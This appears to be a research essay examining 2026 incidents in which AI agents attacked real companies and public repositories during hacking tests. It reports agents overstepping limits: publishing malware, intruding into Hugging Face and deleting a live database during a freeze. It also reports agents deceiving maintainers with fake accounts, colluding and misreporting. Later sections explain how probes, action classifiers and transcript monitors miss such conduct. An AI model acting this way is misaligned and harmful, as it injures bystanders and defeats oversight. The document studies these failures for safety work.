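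The 88 percent counts replays that contained a remark and doesn't measure how strongly the model believed it. A model that went from 1 percent sure to 10 percent sure could start adding "this may be real" to most of its reasoning. The experiment therefore shows that considering the possibility had little influence on what the model did, but not that Mythos 5 knew its target was real and attacked anyway.

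In a blunter edit, the researchers inserted one line stating that the connection led to a live machine on the public internet, not to an emulation or replica. Mythos 5 then never went ahead with its original way of publishing the package, although in 22 percent of replays it looked for a simulated place to publish it instead. It would leave a real target alone, but only when the evidence ruled out any other explanation, and few live systems identify themselves that clearly.

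Anthropic inserted a message at different points before a harmful action, telling the model to deal only with systems the task had named. The instruction quickly lost its effect.

| Model turns between the reminder and the action | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

The reminder was still in the input word for word three turns later, but by then the model had produced more of its own activity. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and saw the same pattern in the research model and Opus 4.7. Replays may exaggerate the effect because they begin with a long record of misbehavior that the model can continue.

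The research model's decision to stop was hard to reproduce. When Anthropic replayed the session from the moment the model had recognized a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 percent of replays. It never did when the researchers replaced the company's name with an invented one. When they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the target was real, it backed off every time, compared with 14 percent of the time with a neutral opening.

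The 5.5 percent figure is more reassuring if the model decides afresh each time whether to stop. If every stretch of ten actions gave it an independent 5.5 percent chance of stopping, it would stop within 100 actions 43 percent of the time and within 500 actions 94 percent of the time. If its decisions are strongly correlated, a model that doesn't stop at once might continue indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

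In further replays, Anthropic gave the research model only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real. The model correctly concluded that they were real and never attacked, but it always looked for another target that might be simulated. A model that does this often enough will sooner or later mistake a real system for a practice one. The research model was much more likely to quit when it had an approved way to abandon the task, so its persistence came partly from not having one.

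### A real company, supposedly with permission

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It wrote in its reasoning that it had found a real website with real users. When asked during the attack, it said the company was real 89 percent of the time and that it was authorized to access the system 75 percent of the time.

So far, z has been either "practice" or "live". This incident needs a second component for whether the agent has permission. A security tester may attack a live system if its owner has agreed, but the same commands are a crime if the owner hasn't. Opus 4.7 correctly concluded that the site was real but wrongly concluded that it had permission, arguing that it could reach the site from the exercise network and that the name matched.

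Anthropic tested the two components separately by editing the transcript at the point where the model found the company. The researchers added a realism cue, a registration record showing that the business had existed for years. They also tried two authorization cues, which indicate whether the agent is allowed to act. These were a banner on the company's system stating that access was not permitted and a firmer prohibition in a message from the operator.

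| Added text | Only read pages or data | Changed data, scanned or tried to bypass a login | Any action against the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 20.8% | about 69% |
| Business registration record | 50% | 16.7% | about 67% |
| Banner refusing access | 20.8% | 2.1% | about 23% |
| Operator's prohibition | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Anthropic had expected the registration record to have no effect, since the model already accepted that the company was real. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per condition. If so, the difference between 69 and 67 percent is compatible with a true effect of nearly 20 points in either direction, but the drop to 23 percent is much too large to be chance.

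It is less certain that permission itself made the difference. A banner that refuses access is also more direct than a registration record, and the operator's message came from a source that models learn to obey. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to show a model an equally direct notice that the site was real, without mentioning permission.

On its own, Opus 4.7 rarely questioned who owned the site or whether it was authorized, doing so in 1.5 percent of replays. Yet when the researchers asked who exactly had given it permission, and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it correctly conceded every time that it had none.

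When Anthropic asked the model what the system was, it gave an average probability of 47 percent that it belonged to a real company that had an arrangement with the organizers, 27 percent that it was built for the exercise, and 25 percent that it belonged to a real company with no connection to the exercise. By those estimates, there was a one-in-four chance that the model was deleting accounts and copying private conversations at a company that had no part in the exercise.

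### Newer models, and a simulation that really was one

The transcripts record what real systems sent back, so Anthropic could give the same text to models that had not been involved. It replayed the transcripts from the decision points and sampled a single turn. With Mythos 5's transcript, Mythos 5 held back in about 23 percent of replays, the newer Mythos 5.1 in about 85 percent and Opus 5 in 100 percent. With Opus 4.7's transcript, Opus 4.7 held back in about 17 percent, Opus 5 in just under half and Mythos 5.1 in 82 percent. With the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 did so about three-quarters of the time.

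Testing a model on one turn in the middle of another model's session is limited, because the model might have avoided getting into that position. In the simulated exercise described earlier, Anthropic ran each model from the beginning. Mythos 5 did severe harm in 82 percent of those runs, compared with about a third for the two newer models. An automated auditor was trying to draw out bad behavior, so these rates are probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment.

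The larger difficulty is that a model which called this exercise a simulation was right, while Mythos 5 was wrong about PyPI. If Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 do severe harm only when they state that their environment is simulated, as in that exercise, their rate of harm on real systems is

P(harm | real) = P(says "simulated" | real) × P(harm | real, says "simulated").

The replication doesn't measure either factor on real systems. If Opus 5 called real systems simulated a tenth as often as it did the artificial ones, and behaved the same way whenever it did, its rate of severe harm would fall from 31 percent to about 3 percent. If it called real systems simulated just as often, the rate would stay at 31 percent.

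The incident transcripts provide a partial check on the missing factor. When asked just before the harmful step, Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real about 65 percent of the time with Mythos 5's transcript and 79 percent with the research model's. It did better than any other model tested but still missed a good many cases. Again, though, the model was reading a session full of another model's arguments that everything was fake.

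Some models were also reckless in tasks other than hacking. In a set of simulated software and data engineering jobs that a model couldn't finish without testing the limits of its sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in about 59 percent of runs, Opus 5 in 15 percent, and Mythos 5.1 in none.

### False belief or biased reasoning?

When Anthropic first described the incidents, on July 30, it attributed them mainly to a false belief. It had told the models that they had no internet access, so they "arguably reasonably" took what they found for part of the exercise. Practice networks often contain realistic details, so a target's realism is weak evidence that it is real. Anthropic considered the episode closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a fault in the models' own aims or conduct. But it noted that Opus 4.7 had continued after recognizing a real system,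 and that Mythos 5's attempts to publish the package fell short of how it should behave. News coverage repeated the explanation about false belief. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) reported that Mythos 5 had believed its upload was part of a simulation.

A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still attributed the internet access to the misconfiguration and announced a deeper analysis. In that analysis, published on September 9, Anthropic withdrew its July claim about what Claude believed, writing that it should not have made such strong statements based on what Claude said it believed. Its new explanation was biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when that could cause harm.

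Much of the evidence still supports the earlier account. The prompts were false, and neither Mythos 5 nor the research model attacked the same target when the text made clear that it was real. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own, coordinating with others or hiding what it had done. It also found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

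But a false belief can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 read the same incorrect prompt and tool outputs as Mythos 5, and they usually held back. The early version of Opus 4.6 never described its surroundings as simulated, yet it still broke into a stranger's machine. Opus 4.7 knew its victim was real. And in the AISI tests examined in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had deliberately turned on internet access, so a misconfiguration can't account for what Mythos 5 did.

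It is harder to say whether the bias was sincere. Anthropic applied its interpretability tools to 234 of Mythos 5's actions in which the model explicitly called its environment simulated. In 44 of them, the tools produced descriptions suggesting that the model registered the situation as real. These descriptions are sometimes false, and Anthropic treats them as weak evidence. The follow-up answers are stronger evidence. Mythos 5 contradicted itself in them, so at least some can't have been honest reports of a belief.

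Recklessness is easier to establish because it doesn't require knowing what the model privately believed. Let p be the chance that the target is real, H the harm if it is, and B the benefit of capturing the flag. Going ahead makes sense only if

p · H < B, or p < B / H.

If the harm from malicious software on a public repository is a thousand times the value of solving one exercise, publishing is justified only if p, the probability that the repository is real, is below 0.1 percent. When pressed, Mythos 5 estimated p at between 1 and 5 percent. It gave these estimates while registering an account, long before it published anything, but it had already committed to the plan. At those odds it should have stopped or asked, even if it was sincere in everything it wrote about a simulation.

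The newest of the three models Anthropic had investigated by July stopped in only 5.5 percent of replays. This undermines Anthropic's July conclusion that the pattern was "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", which was based on that model being the one that originally stopped. The more recent results for Mythos 5.1 are a better reason for optimism, and Anthropic attributes part of the improvement to additional training on when to accept failure.

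Nearly all these experiments come from Anthropic, whose models caused the damage. Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, for an investigation with access to transcripts and staff, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. METR appears to have published no findings on the four incidents by early December 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a separate review that METR published in October, drew only on Anthropic's internal risk report for August, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. The nearest independent support comes from Järviniemi and colleagues, who studied the AISI incident and found evidence of the same motivated reasoning in Mythos 5. Their finding supports the general pattern, but not the particular numbers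 from Anthropic's experiments.

### How much the input revealed

At the start of each run, there was no sign in the input that the stakes had changed, because a sealed exercise would have had the same kind of prompt. Signs appeared later, as tool outputs accumulated, and they differed between incidents.

| Model | Trace of real systems in the input | What the model did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, early version | Probably faint | Raised the possibility of unrelated victims in 1% of its reasoning passages, then carried on |
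| Opus 4.7 | Plain | Recognized a real company and assumed it had permission |
| Mythos 5 | Plain in most outputs | Explained it away or ignored it |
| Research model | Mixed at first, plain once a real company's name appeared | Misread the mixed evidence, then stopped, as it rarely did in replays |

The entry for Opus 4.6 is provisional because Anthropic has studied that run in less depth. For Opus 4.7, the table covers whether the target was real but not whether the model had permission. Before the researchers edited the transcript, it seems to have contained no clear statement about whether the model was allowed to attack the company. Opus 4.7 assumed it was, though a more cautious agent would have assumed it wasn't.

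A novelty detector might have helped in one of these runs. Mythos 5 was looking for cryptocurrency and phone numbers several hundred actions before it published the package. That is unusual behavior in a hacking exercise, so a detector could have raised an alarm in time. Anthropic did not report testing such a detector. It seems much less likely to have helped with Opus 4.7, which moved from attacking a fictional company's web application to attacking a real one with nearly the same name.

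Even a direct search for signs of internet access produces many hits. After finding the January incident, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for traces such as public network addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2 percent, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Those incidents included seven harmful runs, or about one for every 1.3 million flagged transcripts. A model can review that many false alarms in old records, but people supervising live sessions could not.

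## What do other incidents with AI agents show?

Anthropic had told its Claude models that they were offline, and this false prompt explains part of what they did to real companies. AI agents have also attacked strangers and destroyed live data in other circumstances. It helps to compare these incidents by whether the agent's input revealed that real people or property were at stake and, if so, whether the agent acted on that information.

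### The AISI tests of July 2026

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking practice. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents had a familiar task, finding a protected piece of data. AISI had given them internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the most the models could do.

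In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, took the other two. Anthropic counts nine such runs among the 43 that used Mythos 5 (21 percent) and one among the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge and telling them to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used this material, so their inputs already contained an invitation to leave the exercise.

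Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces AISI's diagram of the most serious run. Mythos 5 searched GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code, for keywords related to the exercise. It apparently mistook a real project it found there for part of the task, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It then used invented names to email the project's two maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. When an outsider warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it and posted a favorable review from a second fake account.

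The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious had opened it in an isolated environment, which the agent could then briefly access. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

The unsanctioned actions began on July 25. AISI noticed them on July 28, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine, and stopped every run within an hour. It had no system for checking the agents' actions as they happened.

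UK AISI lists several contributing causes. Some prompts contained an error that led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the task only by going beyond its intended scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid manipulating people or exploiting the open internet. But in some runs, an agent went beyond the intended scope even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended.

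In *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Stokel-Walker quotes two outside experts who emphasize different causes. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute blames the human decisions behind the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, puts more weight on the fact that agents from several developers take unauthorized routes when these look useful, even though the developers have strong financial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's explanation accounts for why the agents were able to go out of bounds, but 112 of the 122 runs stayed within them, so an open connection and missing filters were not enough by themselves to make an agent do so.

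### What AISI could not determine

AISI wrote in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or to what extent the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario. The evidence at that point was mixed.

A website can be real while the people on it are part of an exercise. A test designer could create a GitHub project with an invented maintainer for the agent to find. A genuine security certificate would show that the agent had reached GitHub, but not that the maintainer was a bystander. The hidden condition z therefore includes whether the people are part of the exercise as well as whether the systems are live.

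Järviniemi and colleagues later tested how much evidence about the maintainer it would take to change Mythos 5's behavior. They took a summary of the session ending just before the malicious change and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real, unconnected person and that the model was on the real internet. In some trials, they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator that had no internet access supplying the tool outputs. In others, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

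After about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every trial the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section with an explicit instruction not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 trials. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 percent.

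The prohibition therefore worked much better than the evidence, as it had for Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's replays. But the 16 additions had less effect than Anthropic's work with Mythos 5 might suggest, where a single line stating that a target was live stopped the model from attacking it. The two experiments used different targets. AISI also put the new facts in a long summary that still contained older, contradictory claims, whereas Anthropic's line allowed no other explanation. In practice, evidence about a live system is more likely to be scattered among other notes, as in AISI's version.

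The model's arguments were often poor. For example, Mythos 5 concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for Anthropic's coding agent. A human programmer who uses the agent would have the same file, so it is no evidence either way.

Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers. All 15 favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would permit the attack. Mythos 5 used such arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers interpret this as motivated reasoning. But the researchers knew the maintainer was real, and people tend to overlook weak arguments for a conclusion they know to be true. This might explain some of the imbalance, but not why Mythos 5 continued attacks after saying, when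 asked, that they would harm somebody.

### The same behavior in other models

The researchers repeated the experiment with other models. Six of the seven, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Opus 5.5 was the exception. The result depends partly on which question the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between answers and behavior was clear in just three models, all Claude models.

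Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 percent of the runs with an attack contained written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In at least 43 percent of each model's attacks, the model wrote nothing about such harm, not even a bad argument or an excuse. A monitor that searches the chain of thought for signs of doubt would find none in those runs.

AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see whether the original incident was a fluke. Each challenge had a permitted target and a history of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

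| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |

Some of the low figures are more reassuring than others. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected practical obstacles, such as difficulty creating an account, so it might attack more often if the attack were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope. But the newer Claude models also raised the possibility that their alignment was being tested much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 percent of runs, so the researchers can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to a situation that doesn't look like a test.

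GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89 percent of runs that its tool outputs were fabricated, so its 32 percent rate may overstate how often it would act the same way on a real network. The other models called the online services real more often than simulated, which makes their results easier to apply to real incidents.

### Agents that knew the attack was out of bounds

Ignorance of the stakes does not explain what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw.

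Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. They reported that roughly 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and that about 700 of these agents later attacked Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

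Many of the agents had impossible tasks and tried to get a passing score anyway. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed interest in learning how the scoring worked or gaining access to it, and 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts. Only 21 mentioned helping other agents, though some agents sacrificed their own chances on the benchmark for the group.

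The agents often wrote that their actions were not what the task intended. The investigators checked between 10 and 30 transcripts for this and found no case in which an agent concluded that attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent noted that the user had authorized only the target server. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

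A few agents did change course. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another had enough access to restart or delete Hugging Face's live machines but decided not to because of the ethical risk. It still went on exploring the company's systems. A third considered emailing the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for their consent. It dropped the idea after one objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people to gain access). So agents could take the stakes into account in particular decisions, but the investigators found that ethical concerns rarely limited what they did.

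No agent alerted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered reporting the hacking or similar misconduct. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had nobody to tell, and didn't look for a way to report the misconduct. Some raised their concerns on the message board instead, as if the other agents were a suitable authority.

The agents' inputs were also very unusual. One agent reacted to finding the message board with "OH MY GOD!", and a novelty detector might well have raised an alarm at that point. But the agents had already noticed the novelty themselves, and it attracted them. An alarm would have helped only if it reached a person with the authority to stop the runs.

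People had an earlier warning on July 4, when heavy agent activity caused an outage at OpenAI that led to a security investigation. OpenAI paused some evaluations, addressed a vulnerability and restarted experiments on July 7. By the next evening, agents were exchanging messages again. They first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers early on July 11. The company locked the remaining agents out on July 13, after most of those involved had stopped running.

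The investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts because they were so long, although it was one of the models involved. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. The investigators also had no access to the research model, so they couldn't restart it from edited transcripts as Anthropic had done with its own models. The agents recognized the attack as out of bounds, but we don't know whether a firmer prohibition or an approved way to abandon the task would have stopped them.

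### A database deleted during a freeze

AI agents can also do damage during ordinary software work. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his approval. Fortune reported that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data by rolling the database back, but he managed to recover it.

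The freeze was an authorization cue, and obeying it would have been enough to make the agent leave the database alone, even if it had no idea whether the records were real. An agent that relied on recognizing live data would first have had to inspect the database correctly.

The agent said afterward that it had panicked when its queries returned no results. This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for an action whether or not the explanation is true. Anthropic's replays suggest that an instruction may instead lose its effect as the agent adds more of its own activity to the session. One accident isn't enough evidence to choose between these explanations.

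### Comparing the incidents

In each of these incidents, the agent was doing a familiar kind of task, and its input contained evidence that should have made it hold back.

| Incident | Real consequence | Cue in the input | What the agent did with it | When people noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI hacking challenge | Malicious code and deception aimed at real people; no known harm | A real website; a maintainer with no connection to the task | Explained it away or didn't consider it | Three days after the first unsanctioned action |
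| OpenAI hacking benchmark | Intrusion into Hugging Face's servers and private data | A real company outside the authorized target | Usually recognized it and carried on | Lockout two days after the first data extraction |
| Replit coding project | Deletion of live business records, later recovered | A declared freeze on changes | Disregarded it | After the deletion |

The table can't show how often agents ignore such cues, because it includes only cases in which something went wrong. Suppose agents encounter a clear warning about a live system in 1,000 sessions and heed it in 990. If the other ten become incidents, an investigator who studies only those ten will find that the agent ignored the warning every time. AISI's 112 uneventful runs don't show how often agents ignore cues either, since an agent may have stayed within bounds because it recognized the danger or because it never thought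 of going outside them.

Incidents also become public only if someone discovers and discloses them. UK AISI reported that traffic through Tor, an anonymity network, set off its alert. If the agent had used only ordinary connections, AISI might have learned of the attack much later or not at all. An organization that finds such an incident in its own records may choose not to publish it.

Searches of old records help, but they also have limits. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases "of similar or worse severity" in a scan of the company's old transcripts, so there could be milder cases that the published count leaves out. UK AISI is auditing its past evaluations for behavior it may have overlooked. It can't simply ask the models, because in separate tests it found that models did not reliably report their own cheating when asked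 and often didn't mention it in their chain of thought.

Incidents are probably hardest to find when the input contains no trace of the stakes. Anthropic's scan, for example, would have skipped any session without signs of internet access. To find such an incident, somebody would have to notice the damage and connect it to the agent. Suppose 100 harmful sessions contain a plain trace and 100 contain none, and investigators find and publish 30 of the first kind and 3 of the second. Plain traces would then appear in 91 percent of the published incidents, although only half of the harmful sessions contained one.

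## Can a detector look for high stakes instead of unfamiliar inputs?

A detector can look for evidence of high stakes instead of scoring how unfamiliar an input is. Developers have built detectors that do this by examining a model's internal activity, the actions it proposes, transcripts of its sessions, or the effects of its actions.

### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's activations as its input. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognize conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. The activations came from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. In simplified form, their preferred probe calculates

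p(x) = σ(Σ_i w_i · (v · a_i)),

where a_i is the list of activations at token i, v is a learned direction that gives each token a score for seriousness, and w_i is a learned weight for how much that token counts. The function σ turns the weighted average into a number between 0 and 1.

For training data, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o invent high-stakes and low-stakes situations and write user messages for each, in a range of tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10. The researchers discarded messages with middling ratings and those whose label depended too heavily on single words such as "minor". They then tested the probes on six other datasets, including medical records, conversations about mental health and requests involving tools.

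The mean AUROC on these collections was above 0.91, similar to that of medium-sized language models given the same task. The probes needed roughly a millionth of the computation, because the monitored model had already produced the activations. But at a 1 percent false alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43 percent of high-stakes cases, compared with 55 percent for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe as a first filter and sending the cases it can't classify confidently to a larger model. Training the probe on as few as 32 labeled examples from the setting where it would be used also improved it significantly.

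*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a similar combination for detecting attempts to use Google's models in cyberattacks. The larger model examined fewer than 10 percent of cases, yet the combination missed less misuse than the larger model did alone.

Probes are harder to use on agents, because every step is another chance for a false alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) points out that a false alarm rate of 5 percent per step becomes 40 percent over ten steps if the errors are independent. Gao also tested whether probes could predict when a small model working as an agent would obey instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual attempts. But with a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5 percent over ten attempts at each task, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent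 obeyed the attacker at least once.

### Described stakes and actual stakes

McKenzie and colleagues define a high-stakes interaction by what its text indicates. GPT-4o assigned the labels by reading that text, so each label depends only on the text. The actual stakes also depend on facts that the text doesn't show, so even a probe that reproduced the labels perfectly would miss any difference in stakes that comes from those facts.

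None of the six test collections compares simulated emergencies with real ones, but the probe's mistakes show how much it depends on wording. It flagged a message from someone who had collected a food delivery through an emergency exit and wondered whether this was wrong, but stopped flagging it when the researchers removed the word "emergency". Conversely, a request for instructions on harassing strangers could get a lower score if it came after a request for a travel itinerary.

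Gao reused the researchers' data and found that a classifier based only on words ranked the cases almost as well as a probe, with an AUROC of 0.940 against 0.945. The probe did better at strict thresholds set by the same rule, catching 50 percent of high-stakes cases while the word-based classifier caught 38 percent. A role-played hospital emergency would therefore probably set off such a probe, and a routine FLUSHDB on a live server probably wouldn't.

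Anthropic's classifiers for cyber misuse have the same weakness in hacking exercises. Anthropic ran them on the transcripts of three of its 2026 incidents, and all of them went off within the first 7,000 tokens, while still processing the exercise instructions. When the classifiers scored only the models' actions, they flagged more than 40 percent of turns in each transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet. They would have ended all three sessions, but they flag so much in hacking exercises generally that Anthropic leaves them off in such tests. Because they go off in nearly every exercise, they can't help anyone find the one connected to real systems.

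Developers could instead train a probe to predict z, using records of which sessions ran on live systems as labels, but the probe might learn only one company's naming habits.

The risk of an action depends on more than the model's internal state. *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States* (2026) studied a probe for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored. The probe's signal still appeared when the model worked as an agent, but it was not enough to determine the risk of the next action, which also depended on how uncertain the model was and what the environment allowed it to do.

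### Classifiers that check each action

Auto mode, the approval system in Claude Code, evaluates an agent's actions before they run. The agent can read files and edit those in the project without a check. For most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, a classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Its first stage gives a one-word answer and leans toward blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage reasons about the same material. This stage compares the action with more than twenty block rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, disabling logs and sending information to a service the user never named. It then considers exceptions and whether the user authorized this particular action.

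The agent receives the reason for a block and can try something else. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code asks the user how to proceed, or ends the process if no user is present.

The classifier's error rates vary widely from test to test. Anthropic first tested it on ordinary actions from its employees' sessions, excessive actions that employees had rejected or someone had later flagged, and artificial data leaks. In August 2026 Anthropic added results for dangerous commands that its paid testers had seen and for attacks written by Apollo Research. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a secondhand summary of an outside stress test, reports much higher error rates.

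| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions allowed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic employees' sessions | 17% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 |
| Artificial data leaks | 5.7% of 1,000 | Not reported |
| Commands shown to paid testers | 11% of 1,053 | Not reported |
| Apollo Research's attacks | 12%, then 7% after changes | Not reported |
| Outside stress test | 81% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |

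Seventeen percent of 52 is only nine actions, so the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but had mistaken something the user said for permission. The stress test used requests with an unclear target or scope, which makes that mistake easier. Auto mode also allows some of the stress test's harmful actions without a check, but even among those that reached the classifier, about 70 percent got through.

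The improvement on Apollo's attacks came mainly from giving the classifier more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. This suggests that the classifier had missed many attacks because it lacked such facts.

Anthropic also worked out that auto mode, had it been running in three of the hacking incidents, would have blocked 66 percent of Mythos 5's actions, 55 percent of Opus 4.7's and 7 percent of the internal research model's. If blocks were independent, three in a row would take an average of about 7 actions for Mythos 5, 11 for Opus 4.7 and more than 3,000 for the research model. The research model would probably have reached the limit of twenty blocks first, after about 290 actions. Real blocks tend to cluster because an agent often repeats similar actions, so three in a row could come sooner. In a few replays, Mythos 5 often tried simple ways around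 a block and was blocked again, while Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real company.

The classifier can have a high block rate without recognizing real systems. By default it trusts only the code repository the user is working in, so it can block an upload to PyPI without determining whether PyPI is real. It would presumably block the same upload in a perfect replica. Anthropic suspects that the research model's block rate was low because its session looked unusually like an ordinary hacking exercise, and the classifier was instructed not to block the intended activities of such exercises. A change in stakes can get past a check this way, because the check applies its rules for routine sessions to any session that looks routine. The Valkey reset would probably look routine too, since the classifier doesn't receive tool outputs.

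### Monitors that read the transcript

A monitor that reads the whole session does have the tool outputs. Anthropic tried one on the same three incidents, using Opus 4.8 with a prompt describing what to look for, followed by a second filter. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions. When Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning and left the user's messages, the tool calls and their results, the rate rose to about 50 percent. The reasoning had repeatedly described the internet as simulated, and the monitor's judgments had followed that description.

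One percent of nearly 1,900 actions is still about 19 flags, but those flags would stand out only if ordinary hacking sessions produced fewer. Anthropic concluded that the monitor would probably have missed the incident.

The agent reasons from the same session that the monitor reads, so its reasoning adds no independent evidence about z. A monitor that treats the reasoning as independent evidence can repeat the agent's mistake. Suppose the tool outputs alone make it 80 percent likely that the systems are real (odds of 4 to 1), and the agent writes that everything is simulated. If the monitor assumes that agents are 19 times as likely to write this in a simulation as on real systems, the odds that the systems are real fall to 4 to 19, and the probability falls to 17 percent.

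That assumption would have been badly wrong for Mythos 5, which described the tool outputs as part of a simulation 72 percent of the time during its incident. Even if it always did so in a genuine simulation, the statement would be only 1.4 times as likely there as in the real incident, and the probability that the situation is real would fall only from 80 to 74 percent.

Removing the reasoning can also make a monitor worse. The same monitor caught about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but it caught the research model only because that model had noticed and described the harm it was doing. The research model's tool calls and their results raised no flags. An operator could run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and investigate whenever either version flags a session, though this would produce more false alarms.

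The people who set up a session can also mislead a monitor. After Anthropic removed Mythos 5's reasoning, the monitor still read a prompt stating that there was no internet access, which may be one reason it flagged only half of the actions.

Auto mode's designers excluded everything the agent writes except its tool calls from the classifier's input, so that the agent could not talk the classifier into a bad decision. When they included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on their test of excessive actions.

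The transcript monitor also works after the fact, so its alarm would have come too late for the companies the models attacked. Anthropic has since built monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. It reports that these monitors reliably catch the behavior in the incidents, but it doesn't give a detection rate.

### Detectors of unexpected effects

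A change in the world may show up in what happens after an action, even if everything before it looked normal. Danesh and Fern (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, built detectors on this principle for simulated machines, such as a walking robot and a lunar lander. They trained models on 10,000 ordinary runs to predict future observations. Then they changed something partway through a run, for example by adding wind, altering gravity or switching off a sensor. The anomaly score at time t is

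A_t = (1/N) Σ_i |o_t − ô_t⁽ⁱ⁾|,

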